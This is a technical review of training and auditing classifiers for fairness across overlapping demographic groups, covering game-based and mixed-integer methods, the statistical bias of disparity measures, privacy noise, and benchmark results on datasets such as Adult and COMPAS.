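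When groups overlap, only the weight on each training example changes. It becomes a sum over all the groups that contain the person, with each group's weight divided by the group's share of the data for that label. An ordinary learning algorithm can still handle a negative sum through random relabelling. Alabi and colleagues scale the weights to lie between −1 and 1, then keep the label of an example with weight s with probability (1 + s)/2 and otherwise reverse it, so a weight of −1 always reverses the label.

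Objectives that never fall when a rate rises, such as the highest group error rate, need only non-negative weights. A gap penalty can fall when a rate rises, because raising the lowest rate narrows the gap.

The algorithm returns a mixture whose objective is within ε of the best possible, provided that the solver is nearly exact and the objective never changes faster than the distance between two lists of rates. For K rates, the grid has about

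(5/ε)^K × K^(K/2)

points. With four rates, such as the FPR and FNR of two groups, and ε = 0.1, the grid spacing is one percentage point, which gives 100⁴ = 10⁸ points. With eight rates, enough for two sexes and two age groups, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The FPRs and FNRs of ten marginal groups would need about 10⁴⁷.

Each grid point can also require many solver calls, up to about 92,000 in the four-rate case. The points at the top of the sorted list have rates so close to zero that usually no classifier can achieve them, so the algorithm rejects many points before it finds one that works.

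A large penalty weight requires a finer grid because it makes the objective change faster. With Γ = 25.5 on the FPR gap between two groups, the objective can change about 36 times as fast as the algorithm allows. Solving this problem to within 0.01 would take a grid of about 10¹⁸ points, even with only four rates. The theorem shows that the difficulty grows only polynomially as ε shrinks when the number of groups is fixed, but the algorithm would be impractical with ten groups.

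### A cheaper route for convex penalties

The advantage of the grid is that it copes with objectives that have several local minima. The usual gap penalties are convex in the rates, so they do not need it. For these, Alabi and colleagues use an older type of method, which replaces the objective with a tangent plane in each round:

1. Compute the rates of the current mixture and the slope of the objective with respect to each rate.
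2. Give these slopes to the solver as weights.
3. Add the resulting classifier to the mixture.

Suppose the penalty is the largest pairwise gap and women under 40 have the highest FPR. The algorithm then trains the next classifier with a penalty for false positives in that cell and a reward for them in the cell with the lowest FPR. If this classifier overshoots, the algorithm changes the weights in later rounds. Each classifier can be badly unbalanced while the mixture approaches the optimum. The number of solver calls grows polynomially with both 1/ε and the number of rates, so training with 32 cells may be feasible.

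The method can also enforce a convex constraint to within ε while keeping f within ε of the best value possible under the constraint. The proof uses a penalty weight of 1 + n/ε for n rates, which is 201 for four rates and ε = 0.02. This is far above the 25.5 in the earlier example, mainly because the proof allows f to vary by as much as n.

Some nonconvex measures can still serve as constraints. Capping the Gini index at any fixed limit gives a convex constraint, so Alabi and colleagues propose trying a series of limits. Capping the ratio of two rates is simpler, because requiring one false positive rate to be at most 1.25 times another is a linear constraint.

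### Training as a game

Other methods adjust the penalty weights during training, which they treat as a game between two parts of a program. The first part, the learner, chooses a classifier that minimises the error rate plus the sum of the constraint violations, each multiplied by its weight. The second part raises the weights of constraints that the classifier violates and lowers the others.

With a multiplier λ on the gap minus 10 points, classifier A has a penalized error of 0.20 + 0.10λ and classifier B has one of 0.30 − 0.10λ. While λ is below 0.5, the learner picks A, and its violation of the limit raises λ. Once λ is above 0.5, the learner picks B, and λ falls. The process never settles on one classifier, but the mixture of all the rounds approaches half A and half B, which is the best solution. The last classifier alone would be either too unequal (A) or less accurate than necessary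 (B).

Cotter and colleagues give a similar warning about non-convex models such as neural networks. The game may have no equilibrium in single models, so ordinary training with multipliers may have nothing to converge to. An equilibrium in mixtures of models does exist under general conditions.

Three methods based on this idea differ in how they handle the second player:

| Method | Second player | What it returns | Guarantee on the training data | Main assumption |
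|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | one multiplier per constraint, with a total of at most B | a mixture of classifiers | error within 2ν of the best; excess over each tolerance at most (1 + 2ν)/B | an exact solver for weighted classification |
| Kearns and colleagues | an "auditor" that searches for the worst group | a mixture of classifiers | error within ν of the best; size-weighted deviation above the tolerance by at most about ν | exact solvers for both the classifier and the group search |
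| Cotter and colleagues | multipliers that respond to the actual rates, while the learner uses a surrogate | a mixture of at most m + 1 models for m constraints | small violation of the actual constraints; loss close to that of the best model that meets the surrogate constraints | convex loss and surrogates, or a nearly exact solver; some model meets the surrogate constraints with room to spare |

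In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, ν is the most that either player could still gain by changing its choice when the algorithm stops. The violation is at most (1 + 2ν)/B, which is the earlier penalty-weight bound with B in place of Γ, a range of 1, and 2ν in place of ε. With ν = 0.01, B must be at least 51 to guarantee a violation of at most 0.02.

The number of rounds grows with the square of B/ν but only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. For equal FPR and FNR, the worst case is about 1.2 billion rounds with four cells and about 2 billion with 32. Adding groups therefore increases the computation far less than it does with the grid. The algorithm can stop much earlier than the worst case, since it checks in each round how much either player could gain. The groups may overlap, because each constraint can refer to any set of people defined by their features, attributes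 and labels.

Assuming an exact solver is a strong assumption. Agarwal and colleagues instead use logistic regression and boosted decision trees, neither of which is certain to find the classifier with the lowest weighted error. If the solver misses a better classifier, the stopping check will not detect it either, so the algorithm may stop too early and report a better result than it has reached. Fairness violations are still easy to count.

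For a developer who wants a single classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the classifier with the best trade-off. This is practical for two groups. With four groups and constraints on both FPR and FNR, the grid has six dimensions, which they think would take too much computation to search.

Kearns and colleagues address families with too many groups to list. Their auditor searches for the group with the largest size-weighted deviation from the population FPR and puts the whole penalty on it. The learner responds to the accumulated penalties, with random noise added to keep its response from changing too sharply. Both tasks are weighted classification problems. The learner predicts the labels, while the auditor searches for a rule based on the protected attributes that picks out people who receive unusual decisions.

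The theorem guarantees polynomial time, but the number of rounds grows quickly as ν, the allowed error in the size-weighted score, shrinks. The number of rounds is 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴, where n is the number of people and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10,000 people and δ = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds for ν = 0.05. An error of 0.05 is far too large to be useful, because protecting women under 40 in the worked example required a tolerance of 0.001. With ν = 0.001, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ rounds.

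Kearns and colleagues therefore implement a simpler version, called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It converges in the limit, but they have no polynomial bound on how long that takes. Their implementation also uses linear regression in place of exact solvers, so the theorem does not apply to the program they ran.

In the method of Cotter and colleagues, only the learner needs gradients. Updating a multiplier requires only the current violation, which the program can compute from actual decisions. The learner therefore uses a smooth surrogate, while the multipliers are updated from the true rates. If the surrogate makes a gap look smaller than it is, the multiplier keeps rising until the real gap closes. If the surrogate exaggerates the gap, the multiplier falls once the real constraint holds, and the model keeps some accuracy that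 it would have lost under a constraint on the surrogate.

The two players now pursue different objectives, which makes an ordinary equilibrium hard to find, so Cotter and colleagues prove their result for a weaker kind. The resulting mixture nearly meets the actual constraints, but the theorem compares its loss only with that of models that meet the surrogate constraints. When the FPR gap is limited in both directions, the hinge bounds from the previous section cannot both be below 1, so no model meets the surrogate constraints at any tolerance below 1. At those tolerances, the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy, and the assumption that keeps its limit on the actual violation small no longer holds. One-sided constraints, such as a minimum rate for each group, need not have this problem.

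The convergence proof for gradient steps requires a convex loss and convex surrogates, as with linear models. For neural networks, Cotter and colleagues propose running the same procedure but acknowledge that it then has no guarantees. They can still save a series of models during training and use linear programming to find the best mixture of them, based on the actual rates rather than the surrogates. The mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. In a test with four constraints, it kept 3 of 100 models.

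### The best possible classifier when groups overlap

Yang and colleagues derive the form of the most accurate classifier under constraints on overlapping groups when the developer knows everyone's true probability of a positive label. This classifier mixes two weighted classifiers, and both the weights and the mixing probability can differ from cell to cell, even if the constraints apply only to marginal groups. The theorem assumes that group membership depends only on the protected attributes, that some classifier meets the constraints, and that the true probabilities are spread out smoothly instead of bunching at particular values.

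With two classes and constraints on FPR, a short calculation shows where the cells come in. A false positive costs 1 as an error, plus or minus an amount for each group that contains the person. If the total cost is w, it pays to mark someone positive when their probability of a positive label is above w/(1 + w). Suppose the constraints add 0.3 to the cost for women, subtract 0.2 for men, add 0.2 for people under 40 and subtract 0.2 for older people:

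| Cell | Cost of a false positive | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Women 40 and over | 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 | 52% |
| Men under 40 | 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 50% |
| Men 40 and over | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 38% |

Marginal constraints cannot set the four thresholds independently, because being under 40 adds 0.4 to the penalty for both women and men. If only women under 40 have a high FPR, constraints on each age-sex cell can raise the penalty for that cell alone, but marginal constraints cannot.

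The result also suggests a training method that needs little computation. The developer estimates everyone's probability once, with any standard model, and then adjusts only the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that this method converges to the optimal classifier as the data grow, provided that the probability estimates converge to the true probabilities. But the method uses each person's protected attributes at the time of the decision, and Alabi and colleagues note that it may be illegal for a lender's decisions to depend on sex. The game-based methods need the attributes only during training.

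### Exact optimisation

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* avoids surrogates, randomised classifiers and assumed solvers by writing the whole training problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that equals 1 if the classifier marks the person positive and 0 otherwise. Constraints tie these variables to a simple model, such as a linear rule or a small decision tree. The objective counts actual mistakes, weighted so that both labels matter equally, and linear constraints limit each group's size-weighted FPR deviation.

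A solver for such programs searches combinations of values and rules out regions that cannot contain a better solution. If it finishes, it returns a single classifier and a proof that no other classifier in the chosen class does better on the training data.

Including a constraint for every group would be impractical. One of the paper's census datasets has 12 protected attributes, whose combinations define about 56 million groups. The method therefore starts without group constraints. Each time the solver finds a promising classifier, a second mixed-integer program searches for a group whose deviation exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, the method adds a constraint for that group and continues. In the reported runs, it added at most 47 such constraints.

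If the second program completes its search and finds no violation, every group in the family is within the tolerance on the training data. This is a stronger guarantee than any game-based method gives in practice, but it covers only the size-weighted measure. The experiments mostly used a tolerance of 0.01, and the worked example would be within it even though women under 40 have an FPR of 30%.

The other limitation is computing time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper recommends the method for small, interpretable models and acknowledges that it scales poorly. The solver proved that it had found the worst group when it searched groups defined by combinations of attribute values, but it reached its time limit without a proof when it searched groups defined by linear rules.

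### How hard it is to audit many groups

An auditor can check a short list of groups by counting. Five yes-or-no attributes define 243 groups, if a group can leave any attribute unspecified, and a computer can check them all instantly. Twenty attributes define about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues show that searching a large family of groups for an unfairly treated one is as hard as a well-known learning problem, finding a rule that predicts noisy labels better than guessing.

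The connection between auditing and learning is easiest to see when the overall FPR is 50%. If a group has a share q of the negative labels and an FPR that is d above the population rate, a simple rule can predict the classifier's decisions on people with negative labels. The rule predicts "positive" for members of the group and "negative" for everyone else, and it is correct for a fraction 0.5 + 2qd of these people. In the gerrymandering example, black men are a quarter of the population and their FPR is 50 points too high, so the rule predicts 75% of the decisions correctly. Conversely, any rule based on the protected attributes that predicts the decisions better than chance defines a group with an unusual FPR. A good auditing algorithm is therefore also a good learning algorithm, and vice versa.

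This learning problem is hard in the worst case even for simple rules. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under "standard complexity-theoretic intractability assumptions", no polynomial-time algorithm can always audit groups defined by combinations of attributes, by linear thresholds or by polynomial thresholds of bounded degree. They do not specify these assumptions in the theorem. For the first two kinds of group, the assumption is that P differs from NP, because classic results show that finding a rule of the required form is NP-hard.

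Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that, even with few groups, it is computationally hard to find a linear classifier that approximately minimises the hinge loss subject to equal false positive rates. This result concerns training rather than auditing, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random k-XOR formulas. Refuting such a formula means certifying that a random system of parity equations has no assignment that satisfies nearly all of them.

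Both assumptions differ from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of at most three terms can be true. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of problems, explains that the hypothesis rules out any algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n.

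An algorithm can beat that limit and still take more than polynomial time, as one with a running time of 2^√n does. Disproving the hypothesis therefore does not settle whether P equals NP, and it does not by itself give a polynomial-time method for refuting random k-XOR formulas. Neither hardness result depends on the hypothesis, but a stronger claim, such as that auditing must take fully exponential time, needs an assumption of that kind.

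A heuristic search can succeed on a particular dataset even when the problem is hard in the worst case. If it finds a group with a large deviation, anyone can confirm the result by counting, but if it finds nothing, a worse group may still exist. For groups defined by linear rules, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* reports that its solver consistently found groups with notably larger deviations than the heuristic auditor of Kearns and colleagues had found.

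## What limited data can establish about many groups

Suppose a classifier has a true false positive rate of 10% in each of 20 separate groups, and an auditor has data on 50 people with negative labels from each group. The observed rate for each group has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the 20 observed rates are on average about 3.7 standard errors apart, a gap of about 16 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

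Ten times as much data would cut this false gap to about 5 points. Bringing it below 1 point would take about 12,500 people with negative labels in each group. The guarantees in the previous section apply to rates on the training data, so an algorithm that meets them evens out gaps caused by noise along with any real disparity.

### Why summary measures overstate disparity

Each group's estimated rate can be right on average while a measure of the disparity between groups is too high on average. As with small training batches, noise in either direction makes a disparity of zero look larger. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Lum and colleagues use it to show that the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the mean are biased upwards. The same argument applies to the largest pairwise gap.

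For the variance of the rates across groups, they derive the exact size of the bias:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example with 20 groups, the true variance is zero but the formula gives 0.0018, so an auditor would see a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points between identical groups.

Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and found that all six disparity measures they studied were too high on average. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. If the true accuracy is 90% in every group, the expected gap between the best and worst observed groups is about 2 percentage points with five groups and about 26 with 150. A developer who compared disparities by age (15 groups) and by language (40 groups) could conclude that language was the bigger problem even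 if the true disparities were the same.

Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias from the variance. To attach an interval to the result, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of each group's members with replacement, recompute the measure, repeat this many times and report the middle 95% of the results. But resampling adds a second layer of noise to rates that already contain one. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers from each resample. For a group of n people with a resampled rate Y, the amount to subtract before averaging over groups is

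2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n².

The intervals were tested on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 5,000 people in 100 groups. The true rates were either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of the datasets.

| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
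| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were identical, the uncorrected interval never contained the true value of zero, so an auditor who relied on it would have reported a statistically significant disparity every time.

The correction can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the 48,842 records of the Adult dataset and compared its rates across five racial groups and eight age bands. The smallest age band made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The rates may still differ, but groups this small don't provide enough data to tell.

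### Groups that share members

The correction assumes that the errors in different groups' rates are independent. This fails when groups overlap, because one unlucky false positive for a woman under 40 raises the observed rate both for women and for people under 40. Let groups A and B have N_A and N_B negative labels, with N_AB of them in common, and let p be the true FPR of the shared members. Then

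covariance of the two observed rates = N_AB × p(1 − p) / (N_A × N_B).

The variance across groups equals half the squared gap between two groups, averaged over all pairs. Noise raises the expected squared gap between A and B by their two squared standard errors minus twice their covariance. Averaging over the pairs gives

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error − average covariance,

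where the last average runs over all pairs of different groups. The correct amount to subtract is therefore the average squared standard error minus the average covariance. An auditor who ignores the covariance subtracts too much and understates the disparity.

In the worked example of 1,000 people with negative labels, the FPRs of women, men, younger people and older people have a true variance of 0.000047. The average squared standard error is 0.000238 and the average covariance is 0.000078, so noise adds the difference, 0.000160, to the observed variance, which will average about 0.00021. Subtracting the average squared standard error from that leaves a negative number, which an auditor would report as no disparity.

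The mistake gets worse with more attributes. With five independent, evenly split attributes and the same true FPR everywhere, the average squared standard error across the ten marginal groups is 1.8 times the actual noise.

The bootstrap can account for the covariance if the auditor resamples people from the whole dataset and computes every group's rate from the same resample. Resampling each group separately would treat the woman under 40 as two unrelated people. The second layer of noise must still be subtracted. Cells do not share members, so the original correction works for them unchanged.

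Overlap also makes the estimated gap between two groups less noisy. If two groups each have 500 negative labels, share 250 of them and have an FPR of 10%, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. It would be 1.9 points for separate groups of that size, so an auditor who used the formula for separate groups could miss a real difference.

### From the training data to new people

Kearns and colleagues give a guarantee that covers every group and every classifier at once. It concerns their size-weighted score, which multiplies α, the share of all people who are in the group and have a negative label, by β, the distance between the group's FPR and the population rate. Let α̂ and β̂ be the same quantities measured on m randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class H and every group g in a family G satisfy

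|α̂(g) β̂(g, h) − α(g) β(g, h)| ≤ C × √( [(d_H + d_G) log m + log(1/δ)] / m ).

C stands for constants and minor logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. The terms d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the two families. A family's VC dimension is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is. Because the inequality holds for all classifiers simultaneously, it also holds for a classifier that an algorithm chose after seeing the data.

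The bound shrinks slowly as m grows. A linear classifier with 50 features has a VC dimension of 51, and the 243 groups defined by five yes-or-no attributes have a VC dimension of at most 7. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23 for 10,000 people and 0.028 for a million. The score cannot exceed 0.25, and women under 40 in the worked example had a score of only 0.008. Worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic, but this one is too loose to guarantee much about a dataset of ordinary size. Testing a finished classifier on fresh data is much easier, because the flexibility of the classifier no longer matters. Kearns and colleagues note that estimating rates for 2^d groups to within ε then takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε².

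Even a tight bound on the score would leave a small group's FPR uncertain, because getting from the score to the FPR requires dividing by α. If the score is accurate to within 0.01 and α is 5%, the group's deviation from the population rate is known only to within about 20 percentage points. If α is 0.5%, the bound gives no information.

A similar condition appears in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), which studies the gap between two groups' average scores. The gap on the training data carries over to the population only if the trained model does not adapt too closely to its sample and neither group's share of the population shrinks towards zero.

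Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured what they call the fairness generalisation error, which is the expected disparity on new data minus the disparity on the training data. On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute, they compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties. All four methods had a noticeable error, especially with few training examples, and in some cases a penalty doubled it. A penalised model can still be fairer than an ordinary one on new data, but when this error is large, its training disparity is a poor guide to how fair it is.

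Laakom and colleagues also prove a bound on this error for the gap in average predictions between two groups. It grows with the amount of information that the trained model carries about the people in its sample, and with the quantity

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people, this quantity is about five times as large for a split of 950 to 50 as for an even split. The smaller group dominates it, so adding people to the larger group hardly helps.

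### Penalising only what sampling cannot explain

One remedy is to leave out of the penalty any disparity that could easily be noise. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) provides a test that adapts to each group's size. It points out that auditors who ignore estimation error raise false alarms over random fluctuations and overlook small but well-established disparities in large groups. SAFER, the method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, builds on this test and applies the same idea during training. Its main experiments concern the true positive rate, but the same steps work for the FPR.

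A group's significant excess is based on the gap between its rate and the rate of everyone outside it, with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. Otherwise, the excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. In the worked example, women under 40 have an FPR of 30%, against 12.2% for everyone else. With 100 negative labels in the group, a standard interval for this 17.8-point gap runs from about 8.5 to 27 points, so the excess is about 8.5 points. If the group had only 10 negative labels and three false positives, the gap would be the same, but the interval would include zero, so the excess would be zero.

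Training needs a version of this test that works at every step. The Wald statistic, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error, fails in small groups. Suppose a group has five people with negative labels and no false positives, while the other 995 people with negative labels have an FPR of 14%. The group's own estimated standard error is zero, so the gap is almost 13 standard errors. Yet if the group's true FPR were also 14%, it would have a 47% chance of showing no false positives.

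SAFER uses a likelihood-ratio statistic instead. This compares how well the data fit two separate rates with how well they fit one common rate. Let a group have n negative labels and an FPR of r, let everyone else have n′ and r′, and let r₀ be the FPR of both together. The statistic is

Λ = 2 [n × D(r, r₀) + n′ × D(r′, r₀)],

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). For gaps that are not too large, √Λ is close to the number of standard errors. For the group of five it is 1.2, which is unremarkable. In training, the rates are the soft rates from SAFER's steep sigmoid.

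The gate works as follows:

1. Divide the gap by √Λ to get an effective standard error.
2. Multiply this by 1.96, the usual cutoff for a 5% significance level, to get a threshold.
3. Subtract the threshold from the size of the gap.
4. Apply the softplus function, so that clearly negative results count for almost nothing. The penalty is the average of these values over all groups.

| | Women under 40, 100 negative labels | Same FPR, 10 negative labels |
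|---|---|---|
| Gap to everyone else | 17.8 points | 17.8 points |
| √Λ | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Threshold | 7.9 points | 23.6 points |
| Gap minus threshold | 9.9 points | −5.8 points |
| Share of the gradient that passes the gate | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

As training reduces a real disparity towards its threshold, the gate starts to close, so the gradient weakens before the disparity is gone. SAFER therefore adds a small ungated term, equal to 0.003 times the average of √Λ over the groups.

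*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves what it calls a safety property. If every group's gap is below its threshold by at least some margin in the model that ordinary training would produce, the gated penalty's gradient at that model is at most proportional to e^(−margin/0.01), which is 0.0067 for a margin of 5 points. The ungated term adds a contribution proportional to its small weight. When the data show no convincing disparity, the penalty therefore leaves the ordinary model almost unchanged. This property protects accuracy from a pointless penalty, but it does not guarantee that the groups are safe from unfair treatment.

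The 5% level is also only nominal during training, because the model has already adapted to the same data that the gate uses. SAFER uses separate data for the final test. The gate does not adjust for the number of groups either. If there were no disparities, a valid 5% test on 242 groups would still flag about 12 by chance.

### When a small group has a real disparity

A gap that the test does not detect may still be real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports a simulation in which some groups had a true positive rate 15 percentage points below that of a large reference group. The test detected the gap in 9% of groups with about five positive labels, 52% of groups with 30 and 95% of groups with 120. In a companion simulation, the test flagged 7% of groups that had no disparity, so with about five positive labels it could barely distinguish a 15-point gap from no gap.

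Many people would say that small groups most need protection. Lum and colleagues' warning about leaving small groups out of an analysis applies here because a closed gate has nearly the same effect on training. A significance test limits false alarms but not missed disparities. The accuracy lost to a false alarm is spread over everyone, while the harm from a missed disparity falls entirely on the small group. A developer who takes this view can loosen the test. At a 20% level the cutoff falls from 1.96 to 1.28, and the group with 10 negative labels in the table would pass. The looser test would also produce about 48 false alarms among 242 equal groups instead of 12.

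However, penalising every observed gap may not help small groups much either. In the companion simulation, a plain squared penalty reduced the average gap in the smallest disadvantaged groups by 9 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. SAFER, with a similar loss of predictive quality, reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data. The small groups gained even though most of them did not pass the gate's test, probably because they had the same disadvantage as larger groups that did. A small group with a disadvantage that no larger group shared would not benefit in this way.

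The most direct remedy is more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a false positive rate of 20% in one group when everyone else has 15%, an audit needs about 500 people with negative labels from that group. If the group's rate is 17% instead, the audit needs about 2,800. Merging small groups into larger ones gives more precise estimates but can hide the disparity.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group that fails the test as unresolved and reporting its raw gap, its interval and the smallest disparity detectable with the data. When people suspect harm to a very small group, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as documented practice and the features the classifier uses. This division of labour seems right to me, since no choice of penalty can establish from five people's data what would take data from several hundred.

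### Missing and noisy group labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the auditor knows which groups each person belongs to. Health records and loan files often lack this information, and the people who leave it out may differ from those who provide it. American researchers often estimate race and ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods, which gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. An auditor can use these probabilities as fractional memberships, as the fairret software does in training.

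*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting bias in a group's false positive rate depends on how errors in the membership probabilities differ between false positives and true negatives. The accuracy of these probabilities varies by group. For each of the four largest American racial and ethnic groups, a random member gets a higher probability than a random non-member 93% to 95% of the time. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the figure is only 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

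In a case study of osteoporosis risk among 100,000 women on Medicare, Wastvedt and colleagues asked how wrong the probabilities would have to be to undermine a finding of unequal FPRs. When the group proportions had a 20% relative error that was perfectly correlated with the classifier's mistakes, the possible FPR ranges for all four groups they compared overlapped. They regard an error that large as unlikely. When the two kinds of error were unrelated, some differences between groups remained even at 20%.

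Errors in recorded attributes add up when groups combine several attributes. If each of five attributes is correct for 90% of people, and the errors are independent, only 59% of people end up in the right group.

### Noise added for privacy

Developers sometimes add noise on purpose to protect privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. The parameter ε sets how much the probability can change, and smaller values give more privacy but require more noise.

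Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) train classifiers under both privacy and fairness constraints in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*. At each step, their algorithm counts the soft predictions in every cell and adds random noise. Since each person belongs to exactly one cell, one person can change the counts by at most 1 in total. The algorithm then adds up the noisy counts to get the rates of overlapping groups, which causes no further privacy loss.

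For a single release of false positive counts with ε = 1, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. That is an error of 7 percentage points in the FPR for a cell with 20 negative labels, but it is negligible for a cell with 2,000. Summing 16 cells to get a marginal group's count raises the standard deviation to 5.7 people. Adding noise directly to the ten marginal counts would be slightly worse, at 7.1 people, because each person appears in five of them.

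Training takes many steps and also needs noise in the gradients. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Yaghini and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with the privacy parameter ε = 1 and a 10-point gap between groups in the share of positive decisions. This is twice as many mistakes as a model without privacy, which reached 95% accuracy, though they describe the two accuracies as close.

### Changes in the population

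Even if today's rates are known perfectly, they may not hold next year. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses the case where base rates change within groups but people with a given label in a given group otherwise look the same as before. In this case, each group's FPR and FNR stay the same, so rates that were equal across groups remain equal.

Equal error rates across groups may not last when base rates change, because a group's error rate depends on its base rate as well as its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). For example, two groups with the same base rate, an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% have equal error rates. If the base rate then rises by 20 percentage points in one group while both groups' FPR and FNR stay the same, their error rates will differ by 6 points.

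When groups overlap, even the result for FPR may not hold for marginal groups, because the assumption can hold in each cell but fail in the marginal groups. A marginal group's FPR depends on how its negative examples are distributed across cells, and changing base rates can alter that distribution.

An auditor who doesn't know how the population will change can compute the worst disparity over all populations within a set distance of the sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) tested this approach with 10,000 classifiers for credit data, each trained on 1,000 people. The worst-case figure was usually above the true disparity, as intended. But the test treated the full dataset as the true population, so it measured protection against sampling error, not against change over time. For a later population, the guarantee holds only if the change stays within the chosen distance, and the auditor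 can't determine that from the original sample.

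## Controlled experiments on public datasets

Training with a penalty term usually lowers the disparity on the training data. How much accuracy this costs, and how much of the disparity returns on new data, are questions for experiments. Most experiments reuse a few public datasets:

| Dataset | One record | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | a person in US census data | income above $50,000 |
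| COMPAS | a defendant in Broward County | new arrest within two years |
| German Credit | one of 1,000 borrowers | good credit |
| Communities and Crime | one of 1,994 US communities | violent crime rate above a threshold |
| CivilComments | an online comment | toxic |

Recent papers also use prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual US Census Bureau survey, and Taiwan Credit, a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted.

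### What a benchmark comparison can show

In a typical experiment, researchers split a dataset at random, train several methods on one part and compare them on the other. If the methods share the same network and splits, a difference in accuracy at equal disparity probably comes from the penalty. The experiment cannot show whether anyone would be better off if a court or a bank used the classifier. The test data come from the same population as the training data, and their labels have the same flaws.

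Numbers from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. On Adult, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines groups by race, sex, age band and US or foreign origin, while Kim and colleagues use marital status instead of origin. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses only three binary attributes: race, sex and family relationship. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses a version of COMPAS with 4,966 defendants of two races, half of them with a new arrest, whereas ProPublica's main table covers 7,214 defendants. In Communities and Crime, a "group" is a set of communities, such as those with many recent immigrants. The false positive rate (FPR) for this dataset is therefore the share of less violent communities that the classifier wrongly marks as violent, not the risk to any one person.

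The choice of disparity measure can also decide which method wins. Monnier and colleagues compared their penalty with an older one on Adult, using 20 groups defined by race and sex. Both methods aimed at equal shares of positive decisions. At 90% of the maximum penalty weight, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Sum of deviations from the population rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFair | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
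| Older penalty | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

MIFair penalises mutual information, which measures how much a decision reveals about a person's group, while the older penalty targets the sum of deviations. Each method therefore did better on the measure it targets. Neither measure means much without accuracy, because a rule that marks nobody positive would have no disparity on either measure and would be right about 75% of the time on Adult, which is more accurate than the older penalty was.

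### Halving the gaps in false negative rates

In its main comparison, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests SAFER on five tabular datasets. SAFER penalises mainly the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. The gaps are in the true positive rate, and therefore also in the false negative rate (FNR). Groups are defined by any subset of the attributes, so they include both marginal groups and cells.

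The disparity measure is the average amount by which the groups' gaps exceed the margin of error. For each method, the paper tries a range of penalty weights and keeps those that cut this measure to half its value under ordinary training. It then reports the best (lowest) log loss, or average cross-entropy, that these weights achieve on the test data.

| Dataset | Groups in training | Training examples | Positive labels per group | SAFER | Squared-gap penalty | Fairret, two versions |
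|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 4,522 | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427, 0.462 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 2,483 | 36 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.656, 0.637 |
| German Credit | 32 | 500 | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541, 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 15,000 | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.467, 0.462 |
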